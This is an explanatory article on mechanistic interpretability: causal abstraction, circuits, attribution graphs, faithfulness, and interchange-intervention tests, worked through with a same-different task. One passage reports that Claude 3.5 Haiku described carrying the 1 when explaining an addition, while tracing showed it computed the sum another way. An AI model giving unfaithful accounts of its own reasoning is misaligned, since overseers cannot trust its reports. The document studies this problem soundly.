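# When a simplified causal graph genuinely explains a neural network's behavior

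## What is claimed when a graph is said to explain a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers choose the steps and how they fit together, but training sets the numbers used in those steps, called weights, by adjusting them on examples until the outputs are good. A large language model has billions of weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what such a network computes internally. Researchers in this field often produce a small causal graph, or causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each from others, drawn as nodes and arrows. The nodes have readable names, like "the state that contains this city", and the researcher offers the graph as an explanation of why the network answers as it does.

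People want a simplified causal graph of a neural network even though anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and record every intermediate number. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network, but that these facts give them no grasp of the principles behind its behavior. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognize objects, and that students understand those lines perfectly well. People can also read all the weights after training, yet Lillicrap and Kording argued that nobody could say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at those weights. They advised settling, for the time being, for understanding how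 networks learn.

Philosophers of mind long ago faced a version of this puzzle when they asked whether neuroscientists who could record and alter every neuron in a brain would then understand thought. Many authors have argued that they would still be far from it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that researchers have roughly this kind of access to artificial networks, limited only by available computing power. Researchers still need a description that is coarser than the arithmetic but finer than a list of inputs and outputs. The vision scientist David Marr called this the "algorithmic level", and the small causal graph belongs there. Full access does allow unusually strict tests of the claim that a graph describes a network, because anybody with the weights can set every variable in the network, which nobody can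 do with the weather or an economy.

### The parts of a network

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The unit that produces one of these results is a neuron, and its output on a given input is its activation. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations depend on the input, so researchers look in the activations for what the network has computed about a particular input.

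Most language models are transformers, which add some structure to this picture. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of activations for each token position. The name for these running lists is the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as

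$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell$ is the stream as it leaves. The term $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions: for each position it computes how much weight to give the others, then adds in a transformed mixture of what they hold. The term $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of the MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which consists of ordinary neurons and treats each position separately. Since every contribution is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the initial representation of the tokens plus everything that the heads and blocks have written so far. That is a convenience for research, because one can take out a single term of the sum, or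 swap it for another, and watch what happens.

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often use features instead of neurons as the nodes of a graph. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that they take to represent one property, such as the text being about Texas.

### Three kinds of graph

An arrow in a causal graph means that changing the quantity at its tail can, in some circumstances, change the quantity at its head. Drawing an arrow therefore means predicting the effect of an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value and lets everything after it run as usual. People mean different things by "a graph of what the network does", and they differ mostly in what they put at the nodes. The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" will illustrate the differences.

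In an algorithm graph the nodes are concepts, here perhaps city, then state, then capital. Someone who proposes this graph for a network claims that some part of the activations encodes the state's identity, that the city determines the value of this part, and that the answer depends on it. The claim covers every city in the task, not just Dallas. The graph doesn't specify where in the network the state is encoded, so its proposer also has to supply a map from activations to nodes. The formal requirement, called causal abstraction, is that matching interventions on the network and on the graph give matching results.

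A circuit is a graph whose nodes are components of the network, typically attention heads and MLP blocks, and whose edges are the information flowing between them. Someone who proposes a circuit for the capitals question lists particular heads and blocks with their connections, and claims that this subset performs the task while the rest of the network contributes little. Researchers define the task by choosing a set of prompts that require it. In one well-known task, the network must work out which of two people named in a sentence is the recipient of something. Researchers count a circuit as successful if it recovers the network's performance on the chosen prompts. This claim does not cover what any component represents, so a researcher could identify the right heads without knowing what they compute.

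An attribution graph describes a network's computation on a single prompt, using learned features as nodes. To build one, researchers first train a replacement model that substitutes a more readable set of features for the network's MLP blocks (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). They then run it on the prompt, holding fixed which positions attend to which, and compute how strongly each active feature affects each later one. Each effect is an arrow in the graph, and its strength is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs, and the replacement model's errors in imitating the original. Because the full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, the researchers prune it to the parts that most influence the output.

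Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with the Dallas question on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". This part looks just like the algorithm graph, but Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step route, and the chain from city to state to capital leaves it out. Anyone who asserts that this chain is the network's algorithm has made two leaps, from a single prompt to a whole task and from the replacement model to the network it imitates. Lindsey and colleagues guard against the second leap by treating attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses about the network, which they then test by intervening on the network itself.

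Usage in the field is looser than this. For instance, Barez and colleagues apply the word "circuit" to graphs of features as well as graphs of components, and distinguish circuits for a capability from circuits for a single query. The choice of words matters much less than whether a claim is about concepts or components, about one prompt or a whole task, and about the network or a stand-in for it, because evidence for one such claim can provide almost no support for another.

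### Faithfulness and plausibility

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories, accounts of a network with no connection to its internal workings. The usual terms for describing this danger come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers often confused the two or did not say which they were measuring.

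An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the computation it describes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. If a user asks how it got 95, the model describes the method taught in school: add the 6 and the 9, write down the 5, carry the 1. But when the researchers traced the computation, they found two parallel paths, one estimating the answer's rough size and the other computing its exact last digit, which combine at the end. On this evidence, the two-path account is more faithful, though a reader who hadn't seen the tracing results would probably choose the schoolbook account. Anthropic concedes that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. Its guess is that the model learned to explain arithmetic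 from text in which people explain it, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without such text to guide it.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a model can give a wrong answer and a faithful explanation of how it got there. Anyone trying to find out why a system failed needs that kind of explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not score explanations against human-written correct answers, because doing so rewards an explanation for describing what the network should have done.

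Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they understood the network well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Checking whether an explanation is useful does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which a decision supposedly rested. When the decision is right, the system highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, random punctuation marks. Users would soon do better at their task by trusting decisions with highlighted words and distrusting those with highlighted punctuation, although every highlight is false as an account of the decision. The example is contrived, but the argument also applies to graphs. A graph with well-chosen labels gets much of its plausibility from those labels, which a person wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge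 who relies on a convincing but unfaithful account of why a program predicts that a defendant will offend again.

Jacovi and Goldberg think we should not demand perfect faithfulness, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information by design. Anyone who looks will therefore find inputs on which it differs from the process it describes. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and over which range of inputs. This seems plainly right for a graph that replaces billions of weights with a handful of nodes. But it doesn't settle how much faithfulness is enough, and Jacovi and Goldberg left how to measure faithfulness as a challenge to the field.

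### Why matching outputs do not settle the matter

An obvious way to test a graph is to give it and the network the same inputs and count how often their outputs agree. If they disagree on an input, the graph is wrong about that input. But they can agree while using different reasoning processes, as the sum above suggests. One method carries the 1. Another combines a rough size with the last digit, which is enough because exactly one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5. Both methods give 95 and would agree on other sums too. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work they surveyed relied on the false assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, which, if true, would make this test decisive.

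Even complete agreement is not always conclusive. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. It studies very small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and output its color. Running such a network over all the pixels draws a picture, which records the network's output for every input it will ever get. One of the networks came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolutionary search, and drew a skull. The researchers then trained another network by gradient descent, the conventional method, to produce the same skull.

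The two networks were very different inside. Each neuron's output is also an image, so the researchers could inspect every step. The evolved network came close to having a separate mechanism for each regularity in the image. In the trained network, mechanisms that belonged together were split into redundant pieces that interfered with one another. When their weights were changed, networks of the evolved kind were also far better at varying one underlying aspect of the image at a time. A graph that fitted the evolved network could therefore badly misdescribe the trained one while predicting every pixel of its output. These are toy networks, so they do not show how often two large models with similar behavior differ this much, but they do show that no amount of input-output data could rule out such a difference.

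Agreement on intermediate values does not show that two models share a mechanism either, at least not on a single prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues study a prompt, they add correction terms to the replacement model until all its activations and outputs on that prompt equal the original's exactly. They still warn that the two models may use different mechanisms. They compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation in calculus, which agrees with a function at one point but becomes less accurate farther from it. To find out whether the mechanisms are the same, one has to disturb both models and see whether they respond alike.

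### The same-different task

Researchers who develop such tests need a problem small enough that the candidate graphs are easy to write down. A favorite goes by the name of hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects. The correct output is "true" if the pairs are alike in being "same" or "different", that is, if both pairs consist of matching objects or both consist of non-matching ones, and "false" otherwise. In the letter examples of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the inputs (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), which takes a more skeptical view of causal abstraction, uses the task as well, with each object a list of four numbers, and condenses it into a single formula. If the first pair is a and b and the second pair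 is c and d, the formula amounts to this, where the middle equals sign asks whether the two verdicts agree:

$$\text{output} = \big[\,(a = b) = (c = d)\,\big]$$

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give two reasons for choosing this task. Scientists have long used judgments of sameness to study how animals and people reason about relations. The task also has an obvious algorithm, which is to decide whether each pair matches and then compare the two verdicts. But a program could instead count the pairs that fail to match and answer "false" only when the count is exactly one. It would also be right on every possible input, without ever comparing two verdicts. If a network has learned the task from examples and makes no mistakes, its outputs are consistent with either procedure, and according to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, looking at its weights gives no insight into whether it implements the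 obvious one.

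## When is a small graph an accurate simplification of a network?

Two different procedures solve the same-different task without a mistake, so saying that a network uses one of them is a claim about its internal workings. Causal abstraction makes that claim checkable by treating the network as a low-level causal model and the graph as a high-level causal model of the same process. Before the theory was applied to language models, causality researchers developed it to determine when temperature and pressure accurately summarize a gas's molecules, or when voting blocs accurately summarize an electorate.

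### Intervene and translate, in either order

A litre of gas contains about $10^{22}$ molecules. To predict how heating changes the pressure, one could in principle change the motion of every molecule, work out what they all do next, and calculate the pressure from the result. In practice, people predict the pressure directly from the temperature. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, proposed that this simplification is legitimate when it always gives the same answer as the molecule-by-molecule calculation.

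The total cholesterol in a patient's blood is a familiar summary that fails this test. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with diets that changed it gave conflicting results. The total adds together LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect. A graph with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease is therefore wrong, no matter how strong the arrow is.

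Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition like this:

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the low-level model (the network), $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level model (the graph), and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under an intervention $i$. $\mathrm{Run}$ computes the values of all the variables in a model, from the inputs forward. The function $\tau$ (tau) translates a complete state of the network, with all its activations, into a complete state of the graph, and $\omega$ (omega) translates $i$ into the corresponding intervention on the graph, $\omega(i)$. On the left-hand side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right-hand side, we translate the intervention and run the graph with it. If the two sides agree for every intervention that $\omega$ covers, the graph is an exact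 transformation of the network.

The map $\omega$ does not have to translate every intervention on the network. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of 99 voters and a campaign that can run one or both of two advertisements. The high-level model groups the voters into three blocs of 33 and records only each bloc's total and who won. Running an advertisement is the same intervention in both models, but forcing voter number 3 to vote yes has no obvious counterpart among the blocs, so $\omega$ leaves it out. Every intervention on the graph, however, must correspond to at least one on the network. Rubenstein and colleagues also required $\omega$ to preserve order. If one intervention on the network adds to another, its translation must add to the other's translation in the graph. Without this rule, $\omega$ could match an intervention on the graph to no intervention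 on the network.

Rubenstein and colleagues stated all this for probability distributions. The versions for neural networks omit the probabilities because they assume the network is deterministic, meaning that its input determines every activation.

### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern showed that exact transformation is too easy to achieve. Any two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if each has one fixed input, the only permitted intervention is to leave the model alone, and $\tau$ maps every state of one model to the single state that the other reaches. This works because the condition then covers almost nothing. The strength of a claim that a graph "matches" a network therefore depends on the range of inputs and interventions over which it matches.

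Requiring a match for every distribution over inputs rules out this example but not the following one. Suppose that $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model, while the two variables are independent in a second model. The first model allows only interventions on $X_1$, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If $\tau$ leaves states as they are, then pairing "set $X_1$ to 0" with "set both to 0" in $\omega$ is enough to make the models match in both directions, even though $X_1$ influences $X_2$ only in the first.

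Beckers and Halpern therefore derive $\omega$ from $\tau$, so choosing how to translate states also determines how to translate interventions. An intervention on the network fixes some values and leaves the rest open, so it is compatible with a set of network states. If $\tau$ maps this set to exactly the set of graph states in which certain nodes have certain values, then $\omega$ maps the intervention to the one that gives those nodes those values. Otherwise the intervention has no counterpart in the graph. They also require $\tau$ to reach every state of the graph, so that the graph cannot include possibilities that correspond to nothing in the network.

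Beckers and Halpern's strictest definition is constructive abstraction, which gives each node of the graph its own group of low-level variables. The group for node $X$ is $\Pi_X$, and the function $\pi_X$ converts the group's values into a value of $X$. Groups cannot overlap, but some low-level variables may belong to no group. The groups and their functions determine both $\tau$ and $\omega$, so they make up a complete alignment map. Beckers and Halpern suspected that this form would arise most often in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion of causal abstraction.

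Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every alignment of this kind is a combination of three operations. The first drops a variable and connects whatever influenced it directly to whatever it influenced. The second merges several variables into one, whose value is the list of their values. The third merges values, treating different values of a variable as the same. Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red, familiar to philosophers of causation, illustrates this third operation. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. A node with the values "red" and "not red" loses nothing relevant to the pecking, and it is a better guide to what would have happened with another target.

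### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network for the same-different task with hand-chosen weights. It takes four inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1, which form two pairs. Their proposed graph is the obvious algorithm, written as three "same?" gates: $B_1$ compares the first pair, $B_2$ compares the second, and $C$ compares $B_1$ with $B_2$.

The network's first hidden layer has four neurons, which compute the differences within each pair:

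$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

Because of the ReLU, at most one neuron in each pair is active, and both are zero if the two inputs match. The sum $d_1 = h_1 + h_2$ is therefore the size of the difference in the first pair, and $d_2 = h_3 + h_4$ is the same for the second. The next layer also has four neurons, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1 - d_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_2 - d_1)$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. The output neuron combines them with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

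$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\,|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\,\big)$$

An output of zero means "yes", and a positive output means "no". There are only three kinds of case to check.

| Pairs | Example input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Sum before ReLU | Output | Network's answer | Graph's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both same | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
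| One same | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Both different | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes | yes |

The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a mistake. With positive signs, the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly answer "no". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use minus signs in their output formula for a larger network of the same design. The weights cannot be exactly −1 either, because the sum in the middle row would be zero and the network would answer "yes" every time.

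So far, we have shown only that the network gives the right answers. To show that the graph is a constructive abstraction of the network, we assign $h_1$ and $h_2$ to node $B_1$, where equal values mean "same". We assign $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$ in the same way, and the output neuron to $C$. In terms of the three operations, we drop the second hidden layer, merge the remaining hidden neurons into two pairs, and then merge the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "different".

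On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the network answers "no" because only the second pair matches. If we intervene by overwriting $h_1$ and $h_2$ with zeros, the values they have when the first pair matches, the output drops from 0.01 to 0, which means "yes". The corresponding intervention on the graph sets $B_1$ to "same". Since $B_2$ is already "same", the graph's answer also changes to "yes".

One can check all such interventions at once. The output depends on the inputs only through the first hidden layer, where each pair of neurons can only take the values (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Any intervention that uses these values leaves the layer in one of nine states, and the table covers all nine. Researchers use activation patching to run the same kind of check experimentally on networks too large for such a proof.

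The restriction to values that real inputs produce is essential. Suppose we set $h_1$ and $h_2$ both to 5. They are equal, so a careless reading of the rule would count them as "same", but $d_1$ is now 10. If the second pair matches, the sum is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$ and the network outputs "no", while the graph outputs "yes". Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this problem by defining constructive abstraction to cover only interventions within the range of values the network produces on its inputs. The graph also accurately describes the network for inputs of zero and one, but not for all numbers. If the first pair is 1 and 0 and the second is 0.001 and 0, both pairs differ, yet the sum is about 0.008 and the network outputs "no".

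### When concepts share neurons

In the hand-built network, each concept has its own neurons. Constructive abstraction depends on this separation, which sometimes isn't available even for sensible concepts. Beckers and Halpern consider an object with a certain speed, height and mass, and a high-level model that records only its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on the mass, so the three low-level variables can't be divided into one group for each energy. But the same object can also be described by its kinetic energy, potential energy and mass. If the mass isn't zero, this description loses no information, since the speed and height can be calculated from it, and each energy is now a separate variable.

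A change of description that loses no information is a translation (in full, a bijective translation, which means that every state in the old description corresponds to exactly one state in the new description and vice versa). For neural networks the usual example is a rotation. The activations of a layer with two neurons are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and one can describe the same point with a tilted pair of axes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that outputs 1 only if its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. Its two middle variables hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

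$$y_1 \approx 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad y_2 \approx -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

If both inputs are 1, the middle variables are about 1.28 and 0.60. To change the stored value of $x_1$ to 0 without changing that of $x_2$, we have to set the middle variables to about 0.34 and 0.94. Both must change because each holds a mixture of the two inputs. But if we rotate the axes back by 20 degrees, one coordinate is $x_1$ and the other is $x_2$, and the model is as easy to read as if each input had its own neuron.

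Training tends to produce mixtures like this one, but across many neurons instead of two. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers could not match the graph's nodes to sets of neurons in a network trained on the same-different task, but did find a match after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm's graph is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network.

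Translation complicates the idea of an intervention. Setting one rotated coordinate means letting the network compute its activations, rotating them, overwriting a single coordinate and rotating back. The other coordinates keep the values they had, so each neuron's final value depends on the input, and the operation can't be described as setting a neuron to a constant. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore extended the theory to operations they call interventionals, which replace a variable's rule with a new rule that may depend on the old one.

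That category is so broad that it includes almost any tampering with a model, so the permitted operations must also behave like ordinary interventions in two respects. Operations on different targets must give the same result in either order, and when two operations act on the same target, the later one must override the earlier one. Overwriting a rotated coordinate meets both requirements. Flipping a variable between 0 and 1 violates the second, because two flips restore the original value instead of having the same effect as the second flip alone.

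Whether rotations are enough is an empirical question, though much interpretability research assumes that they or other linear maps are. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a counterexample in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Researchers trained these networks to repeat a list of symbols, and the networks stored each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the list in the vector's size. No rotation separates identity from position when they are stored this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable takes a nonlinear form.

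### Approximate abstraction

A single mismatch is enough to make an exact transformation fail. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, regarded this standard as unrealistic for almost every science. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful. Their main example is a model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific, which replaces wind speeds and sea temperatures at many locations with two variables that take few values. Its predictions are close to the actual outcomes but not exact.

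Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues measure how close a graph comes with a single number:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\; \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

The two expressions inside the brackets are the two sides of the exact condition. $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how similar or how far apart they are, $\mathbb{P}$ is a probability distribution over interventions, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the statistic that summarizes the results, such as an average. A researcher has to choose all three, and the choices can change the conclusion considerably.

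Their example is a low-level model that adds whole numbers and a high-level model that adds only multiples of ten, with a translation that rounds down. Given 17 and 25, the low-level model produces 42, which translates to 40. The high-level model receives 10 and 20 and produces 30. It is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and otherwise exact. The average error is therefore 4.5. Beckers and colleagues would take the largest error over all interventions, which is 10. Counting exact agreements gives 55 percent. Because all these figures describe the same two models, calling a graph "approximately" right is not very informative without naming the measure.

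Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score in experiments on networks, is one such choice. $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the average. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues do not think any one measure suits every purpose. They suggest that safety may call for a perfectly faithful account on some kinds of input while errors matter less on others. An average over all inputs would then be a poor choice, because it could hide a failure on the inputs where faithfulness matters most. The formula thus makes precise the degrees of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg called for.

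### What an exact match settles

If a graph is an exact transformation of a network, the results of interventions on the graph also hold for the network. For example, researchers can use the graph to work out what the hand-built network would do if it represented the first pair as matching, without using the network's weights. They can then produce that result in the network by applying any intervention that $\omega$ maps to the one on the graph. An exact transformation of the graph is also an exact transformation of the network, so researchers can simplify a network in stages.

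These guarantees cover only questions that the graph can express. In the hand-built network, overwriting a neuron in the second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the graph. The graph also doesn't represent which of two different inputs was larger. $h_1$ and $h_2$ hold that information, but the graph merges both cases into "different".

The same network can match more than one graph exactly, and Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. The rival procedure for the same-different task, which counts the mismatched pairs, also fits the hand-built network. If all four neurons of the first hidden layer are assigned to a single node for the count, every intervention on that node has the right effect. This graph is a coarser version of the one with three gates, and a network can match it without matching the three-gate graph.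 For example, a network whose only hidden neuron stored the count would have no separate groups to assign to $B_1$ and $B_2$. Even a graph that omits every hidden neuron and has arrows straight from the inputs to the output is exact, though it contains nothing about how the network works.

The definition also doesn't help anyone find a graph. According to Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, most current applications begin with an expert proposing a graph, which is hard when nobody fully understands the network's task, as with protein folding. They try to learn the graph from measurements of the low-level system instead. Their method assumes that the low-level variables influence one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors, and they prove that, under that assumption, these factors form a causal abstraction. This is a strong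 assumption to make about a large network.

The hardest question the definition leaves open is which translations to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a model that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It never stores whether the second pair matches, but comparing the two stored values recovers this. A translation that makes this comparison turns the model into the graph with three gates. The corresponding interventions are awkward, because setting $B_1$ to "same" requires fixing the first stored value and also rewriting the rule that computes the second value so that it depends only on the second pair.

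By the definition, this model uses the three-gate algorithm if the permitted translations include this one, though many people would deny that it really does. The definition doesn't specify which translations are permitted. Limiting them to rotations would add an assumption about how networks store concepts. But if every translation is permitted, the relation becomes trivial, because under mild conditions some translation will fit any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it.

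## How is a proposed algorithm tested inside a network?

The hand-built network for the same-different task is small enough that one can check the three-gate graph against every possible state of the network's first hidden layer. A trained network has far too many states for that, and nobody knows in advance which of its activations, if any, correspond to each node in the graph. Researchers therefore test a graph on a sample of interventions, usually setting activations to values the network produced on other inputs.

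### Swapping a value between two runs

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base input and a source input. To test whether a group of neurons plays the role of a node $X$, a researcher goes through four steps:

1. Run the network on the source input and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite those neurons with the stored values when the computation reaches them, and let everything after them run as usual.
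3. Make the same swap in the graph: give $X$ the value it has on the source input and compute the output for the base input.
4. Compare the two outputs.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares testing a proposed algorithm inside a network to debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same line, copies one variable from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the output changes as expected, that variable controls the output.

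Setting $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero on the base input 1, 0, 1, 1 changed the answer of both the hand-built network and its graph from "no" to "yes". This was an interchange intervention, because both neurons are also zero on other inputs, such as the source input 0, 0, 1, 0. The network answers "no" to that source input too, so the swap can't have worked by carrying over its answer.

When the values come from a real run, the researcher doesn't need to know how the network encodes "same". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that the researcher only has to specify which neurons belong to which node. The activations of those neurons on a source input then represent the node's value on that input. Using real values also keeps the swapped neurons within the range that inputs produce, so the test never sets $h_1$ and $h_2$ both to 5, for example. If two inputs give the neurons identical activations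 but give the node different values, the mapping from activations to values fails, and the graph is wrong about those neurons.

Researchers can also swap the values of several nodes at once, each from its own source input, but the number of tests grows quickly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger version of the network in which each object is one of three shapes. It has 81 possible inputs. Testing one node therefore involves 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs, and testing both middle nodes together involves 531,441 combinations. They could still check every case by computer, but when the inputs are sentences, researchers can only test a sample.

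### Interchange intervention accuracy

As a formula, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the graph give the same output, is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{X\leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs tested, each with a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. $\mathcal{L}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when the neurons for $X$ are set to the values they take on $s$, and $\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the graph's output after the corresponding swap. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If the base and source inputs are identical in every pair, the swaps change nothing, and IIA reduces to the ordinary comparison of outputs.

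How good an IIA of 80 percent is depends on what a bad graph or a bad choice of neurons would have scored. Guessing gives 50 percent when there are two equally common answers, but about 8 percent when there are twelve, as in a question about months. The baseline also depends on how the base and source inputs are paired. If the chosen neurons have no influence on the output, the network keeps its original answer after every swap, which counts as a success whenever the graph also predicts no change. If the objects in the same-different task came at random from ten equally likely kinds, a pair would match only a tenth of the time. The base and source inputs would then agree on whether the first pair matches in $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 82$ percent of cases, so neurons with no influence would score 82 percent.

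*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that causal abstraction theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate, so researchers have to choose them. They can make the test stricter by including many input pairs for which the graph predicts that the intervention will change the answer.

### Catching a rival graph

One rival to the three-gate graph has a single middle node, which holds the value of the first object. Its output rule compares this value with the second object, compares the third object with the fourth, and then compares the two results. The rival gives the right answer for all 16 possible inputs, so testing outputs can't distinguish it from the three-gate graph.

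One rival hypothesis is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ store the first object. The swap described above doesn't refute it, because the first object of the source input is 0, the same as the second object of the base input, so the rival hypothesis also predicts "yes". But if the base input is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the source input is 0, 0, 1, 1, the rival hypothesis predicts "no", because replacing the first object with 0 makes the first pair 0 and 1, which don't match. The network still answers "yes", as the three-gate graph predicts. The first pair matches in both inputs, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are zero on both and the swap has no effect.

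After a swap, the network's answer depends on whether the source input's first object equals the source input's second object, while the rival's answer depends on whether it equals the base input's second object. Since every object is 0 or 1, the two answers agree exactly when both inputs have the same second object, which is true of 128 of the 256 possible pairs of base and source inputs. The rival's IIA is therefore 50 percent, no better than guessing, while the three-gate graph scores 100 percent.

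### Looking for a node in rotated coordinates

The researcher first has to find the neurons that correspond to each variable in the algorithm. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of only 32, and there may be no right choice if the network mixes several concepts in the same neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to solve both problems.

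The small model that stores its two inputs after a 20-degree rotation shows how mixing can make a correct graph fail the test. In the DAS paper's version, which rotates in the opposite direction, the output is "true" if the two middle neurons add up to more than 1.8. Suppose we treat the first neuron as storing $x_1$. On the base input (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, and on the source input (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. If we replace the first neuron's base value with its source value, the sum is $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network outputs "false". The graph predicts "true", because both inputs should now count as 1.

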